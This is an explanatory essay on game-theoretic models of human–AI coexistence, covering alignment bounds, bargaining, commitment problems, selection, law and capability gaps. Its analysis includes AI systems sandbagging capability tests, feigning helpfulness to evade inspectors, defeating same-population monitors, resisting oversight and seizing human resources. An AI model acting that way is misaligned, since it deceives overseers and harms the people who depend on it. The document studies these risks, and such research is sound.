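Humans and AI may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. Suppose conflict would leave humans with half of what they had before AI. If AI had nearly all the bargaining power, it could push them down to that level, even if it depended on them completely. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of settings. Without alignment, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the settings, so they are not probabilities.

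Competition among AI systems for human partners would raise what humans receive, but only up to the value of what humans add, which is zero once AI needs nothing from humans.

### How much alignment humans would need

If AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, only alignment can keep humans at their baseline. Let k be AI capability, measured as the output that AI could produce towards its own goal with all the resources. Leaving humans a share x costs AI k × x of that output and gives humans a payoff of 0.632. AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if

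α × 0.632 > (1 - α) × k × x

which gives a lower bound on alignment:

α > k × x/(k × x + 0.632)

The bound holds however the two sides bargain. If AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the requirement is slightly stricter, because AI must still want to give humans more when they reach their baseline. The table shows both figures.

| AI capability (k) | Human productivity (s) | Share humans need (x = 1/s) | Lower bound on α | α needed if AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
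|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.61 | 0.73 |

In the third row, humans need only 1% of the resources, but AI would have to give human welfare about 158 times as much weight as its own goal. This is because the human payoff can never exceed 1, while AI could use that 1% to produce another 100 units towards its goal. In the last row, human productivity has risen as fast as AI capability, and the bound is back at 0.61.

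The individual numbers mean little, because α depends on the units chosen for the two payoffs, but the trend is more informative. The required alignment approaches 1 only if extra resources become ever more valuable to AI, compared with their value to humans at the baseline. Mohseni assumes this, calling it the premise of insatiable goals, and also assumes that growing capability makes AI more independent, strengthens its bargaining power, reduces its losses from conflict, and increases humans' losses.

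The required alignment depends heavily on the insatiability premise, that the value of AI's goal grows with capability. Among the combinations in which AI had high independence and bargaining power and conflict was very damaging for humans, the median required alignment was 0.984 with this premise and 0.511 without it.

The formula gives some reason for optimism about technological maturity. If AI systems double their resources without improving their designs, k doubles, but humans need only half as large a share to have the same amount as before, so k × x and the bound stay the same. Better designs raise the bound, because AI could then do more with each joule it leaves to humans, but at maturity designs have almost stopped improving. The bound could therefore level off even while AI systems spread to other stars.

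Diminishing returns would reduce how much an AI population loses by leaving resources to humans. If its output towards its goal grew with the square root of its resources, a population with a million times as many resources would gain only a thousandth as much from one more joule, so it would lose very little by leaving that joule to humans. But this depends on the AI's goal as well as its capability. An AI system that wanted as many copies of itself as possible would value the last joule as much as the first, even if extra resources no longer made any copy more capable.

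### Promises made while power is shifting

Humans who expect to lose their leverage might bargain for good terms in advance, but AI may have no reason to keep those terms once it is stronger. Mohseni models this problem with two periods. After the first period, humans can halt the development of more capable and independent AI, which preserves the existing terms. If they let it continue, the two sides bargain again with AI in a stronger position.

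Humans may then halt development even when both sides could gain from continuing. In one worked example, these wasteful halts occurred in 65% of the possible later situations with no alignment, and in 86% at an alignment of 0.8. At 0.8, the AI population cared enough about humans to give them everything in the first period, so humans had more to lose. The halts disappeared once alignment rose slightly above 0.995.

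A binding commitment would solve the problem, but it must bind a party that may later be able to outthink its enforcers. Mohseni concludes that people should set up such commitments while they can still halt development.

Humans also need to know how capable AI has become. If they would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable system does better by hiding its ability, whether it is aligned or not. In the model, all highly capable systems do this as long as hiding has little downside and such systems are not too common. A treaty that gave humans more protection whenever tests showed a wider capability gap could give AI systems the same incentive to underperform on those tests.

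### Selection and chokepoints

An aligned AI population might not stay aligned, because a variant that leaves resources to humans has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. If aligned variants give up 1% of their resources each round, a misaligned variant that starts as one in a million and goes unpunished would become the majority after about 1,400 rounds of growth.

Sanctions can prevent this. Mohseni finds that misaligned variants fail to spread if

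chance of detection × share of resources removed > share that aligned variants leave to humans

If monitors catch 10% of misaligned variants each round and remove half of their resources, misaligned variants lose 5% on average, which is more than the 1% they keep by giving humans nothing. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants become more common. In this example, aligned variants would still win if fewer than 80% of the population were misaligned. If they gave humans 4% instead of 1%, that threshold would fall to 20%. AI systems that give humans more therefore need stronger protection from their competitors.

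A single well-aligned AI system would not be enough either. If several systems all cared about humans to some extent, each would prefer that another system pay to support humans. The systems that gave humans more would grow more slowly and control a shrinking share of the economy.

Human leverage may also belong to only a few people. If several identical groups can supply something that AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than its disagreement payoff. A group that controls a chokepoint, such as the supply of advanced chips, can hold out for more. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5% of the population who control such a chokepoint stay above their baseline without any alignment until AI is 92% independent. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when AI is only half independent. The difference comes from his assumption that this majority has less bargaining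 power and more to lose from conflict.

### Unequal partners in biology

Some mutualisms, which are relationships between species that benefit both, have lasted between very unequal partners. Mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the host's nucleus, so the host controls their reproduction, but it still needs them. Mohseni cites a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done.

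Draught animals lost their usefulness much faster. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. Horse numbers later rose again, mainly because people enjoyed riding and keeping them. Their numbers then depended on human affection, much as human welfare would depend on alignment if AI no longer needed people.

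These cases show that a weaker partner can survive for a very long time without being free. Humans who lived on similar terms might be safe and comfortable, but AI systems would decide how many humans there were and how they lived. The analogy is weakest where foresight matters, because people, unlike the horses that tractors replaced, can foresee that machines might replace them and bargain for future support while they are still needed.

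### A model of coevolution

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes one way evolution could favour AI systems that help humans. Copies of an AI system that share software or infrastructure can all fail at once. If humans mainly repair the copies that have helped them, helping works like insurance. It takes resources that a system could have used to grow, but more of its copies survive a failure.

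Natural selection then favours a mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour. If humans give no other rewards and always repair the right copies, the favoured share of helpful behaviour is

(chance of failure ÷ cost of helping) - (1 - chance of failure) × (AI repair capacity ÷ human repair capacity)

If each generation of AI has a 2% chance of failure and a copy gives up 10% of its resources, the share is 20% when AI cannot repair itself. It falls to about 10% when AI's own repair capacity is a tenth of what humans provide, and to zero at about a fifth. People must also choose well which copies to repair. Even if AI could not repair itself, they would have to repair helpful copies more than about 86% of the time and selfish ones less than about 14%.

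Several pressures could weaken this insurance. AI systems could invest in repairing themselves. A growing AI population could spread a fixed amount of human help too thinly. People might also leave it to others to tell helpful systems from selfish ones, since everyone benefits when someone does this.

Helpful behaviour can survive at a level too low to sustain humans. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of them, helpful behaviour reached the level humans needed within ten human generations. Early failures helped because they slowed AI's growth while the human population was still building up its capacity for repair. When AI could not repair itself at all, it could not drive humans to extinction, because fewer humans meant fewer repairs.

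Direct human control has limits too. In one example, punishing selfish AI systems favoured genuine helpfulness only if the penalty removed between 12% and 56% of their growth. Weaker penalties left selfish systems with an advantage. Under stronger ones, systems did better by only appearing helpful, because inspectors sometimes punished helpful systems by mistake. This qualifies Mohseni's result about sanctions, since a heavier sanction is safer only if inspectors can tell genuinely helpful systems from those that only appear helpful.

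The effects of control can also fade quickly once it ends. If helping puts a system at a 5% disadvantage and brings no reward, the ratio of fully helpful systems to selfish ones falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation.

The model's thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the numbers involved. At technological maturity, AI systems could probably repair themselves at least as well as humans could repair them. Humans would then no longer be useful as insurance, so the model is more relevant to the years before maturity.

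### Law, rights and limited goals

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who want only a comfortable life takes few resources, and an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have. Mohseni accepts this. If AI can achieve all its goals without taking resources from humans, humans keep their baseline even though neither side needs the other.

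He disagrees about people who also want to be able to correct AI. An AI with a modest goal would still prefer that nobody interfered with it. The more often human oversight changes what AI does, the more AI must care about humans to accept that oversight. AI could also harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. The economics writer Noah Smith expects people to keep well-paid jobs because the amount of AI is limited, but he makes an exception for this danger.

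In a 2009 post, Hanson argued that people should care less about whether AI systems share their values than about whether all parties accept the same law. Humans could then live on income from their property, like pensioners. His argument is strongest if AI systems need property law among themselves, because a system that helped to rob humans might worry about being robbed next.

Hume gives the example of Europeans, who enforced property rights among themselves while they took land from Native Americans, whom they considered outsiders. AI systems could likewise enforce property rights among themselves and exclude humans. Excluding humans would be harder if minds varied continuously, from people with ordinary brains through enhanced people and uploads to the most capable AI systems. A rule that allowed the strong to take from the weak would then threaten many of the minds that had to enforce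 it.

Even a perfectly enforced law might not preserve the human share of wealth. If humans spent 1% of their capital each year while AI systems earned the same returns and spent nothing, the ratio of human to AI wealth would halve about every 70 years. Humans could still live well, but they would have fewer and fewer resources to defend the law.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts. Humans and AI would then have a reason to keep trading instead of fighting. This works while future trade is worth more to AI than anything it could seize. At an interest rate of 5%, trade worth 10 a year has a present value of 200, so AI would not give it up to seize something worth 100. If humans contribute less and the trade is worth only 2 a year, its present value falls to 40, and AI would gain more by seizing.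 Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them.

Chakraborty is more hopeful about institutions in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (2026). In his simulations, well-governed relationships between humans and AI settle into a stable state with very little domination. Too little governance can lead to domination, and too much can hold back development. His equations include governance as a stabilising force, so the result assumes that somebody can govern. If the capability gap were wide, humans could govern only with the help of AI systems they could trust.

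### Terms under a frozen, widening or closed gap

A frozen gap makes promises easier to keep. Neither side expects to be much stronger next year, so neither has a reason to attack early or wait for better terms. The terms could last as long as a locked-in social order, possibly millions of years. How good the terms were would depend on when the gap froze. If AI still needed human work, people would have leverage for as long as that need lasted. If it did not, and people could not make it worse off in other ways, they would be in the position of Hume's creatures, and the terms would be stable only because people could not change them. A frozen gap would not stop selection among AI systems, so terms that depended on alignment could still deteriorate.

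If the gap widens, threats that once deterred AI can stop working. Suppose a fully independent AI population could produce 1,000 units towards its goal with all the resources, and humans need 1% of those resources and can destroy 50 units in a fight. The AI population would lose 10 units by leaving humans their share, so it has a reason to avoid the fight. If better designs raise its output to 10,000 units and humans can still destroy only 50, it would give up 100 units by leaving them the same share, so the threat no longer deters it.

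More resources alone would not have this effect. If AI reached 10,000 units by controlling ten times as many resources, humans would need only 0.1% of the new total. AI would still give up 10 units, so a threat to destroy 50 units would still work, as long as AI systems had not spread beyond the threat's reach.

Parity would restore human leverage, even if neither side needed the other. If a war would destroy 30% of what AI could produce, the AI population would rather leave humans up to 30% of the resources than fight. AI systems would then have a selfish reason to seek human consent and respect human rights. Those rights would also be less vulnerable to a gradual loss of alignment. A capability gap among humans would remain, so people with unaltered brains would be protected only if their enhanced or uploaded relatives stood up for them.

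Equality would also bring back the ordinary problems of politics. Equals form alliances, misjudge one another and sometimes fight, as the great powers of Europe did in 1914. The approach to parity could be the most dangerous time. AI systems would lose relative power as humans caught up, and humans could not easily make a credible promise to respect today's terms once they were stronger. AI systems might therefore try to block enhancement and uploading while they still could. Humans could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance to limits on their future power, such as a fixed share of resources, which humans and AI systems would enforce jointly.
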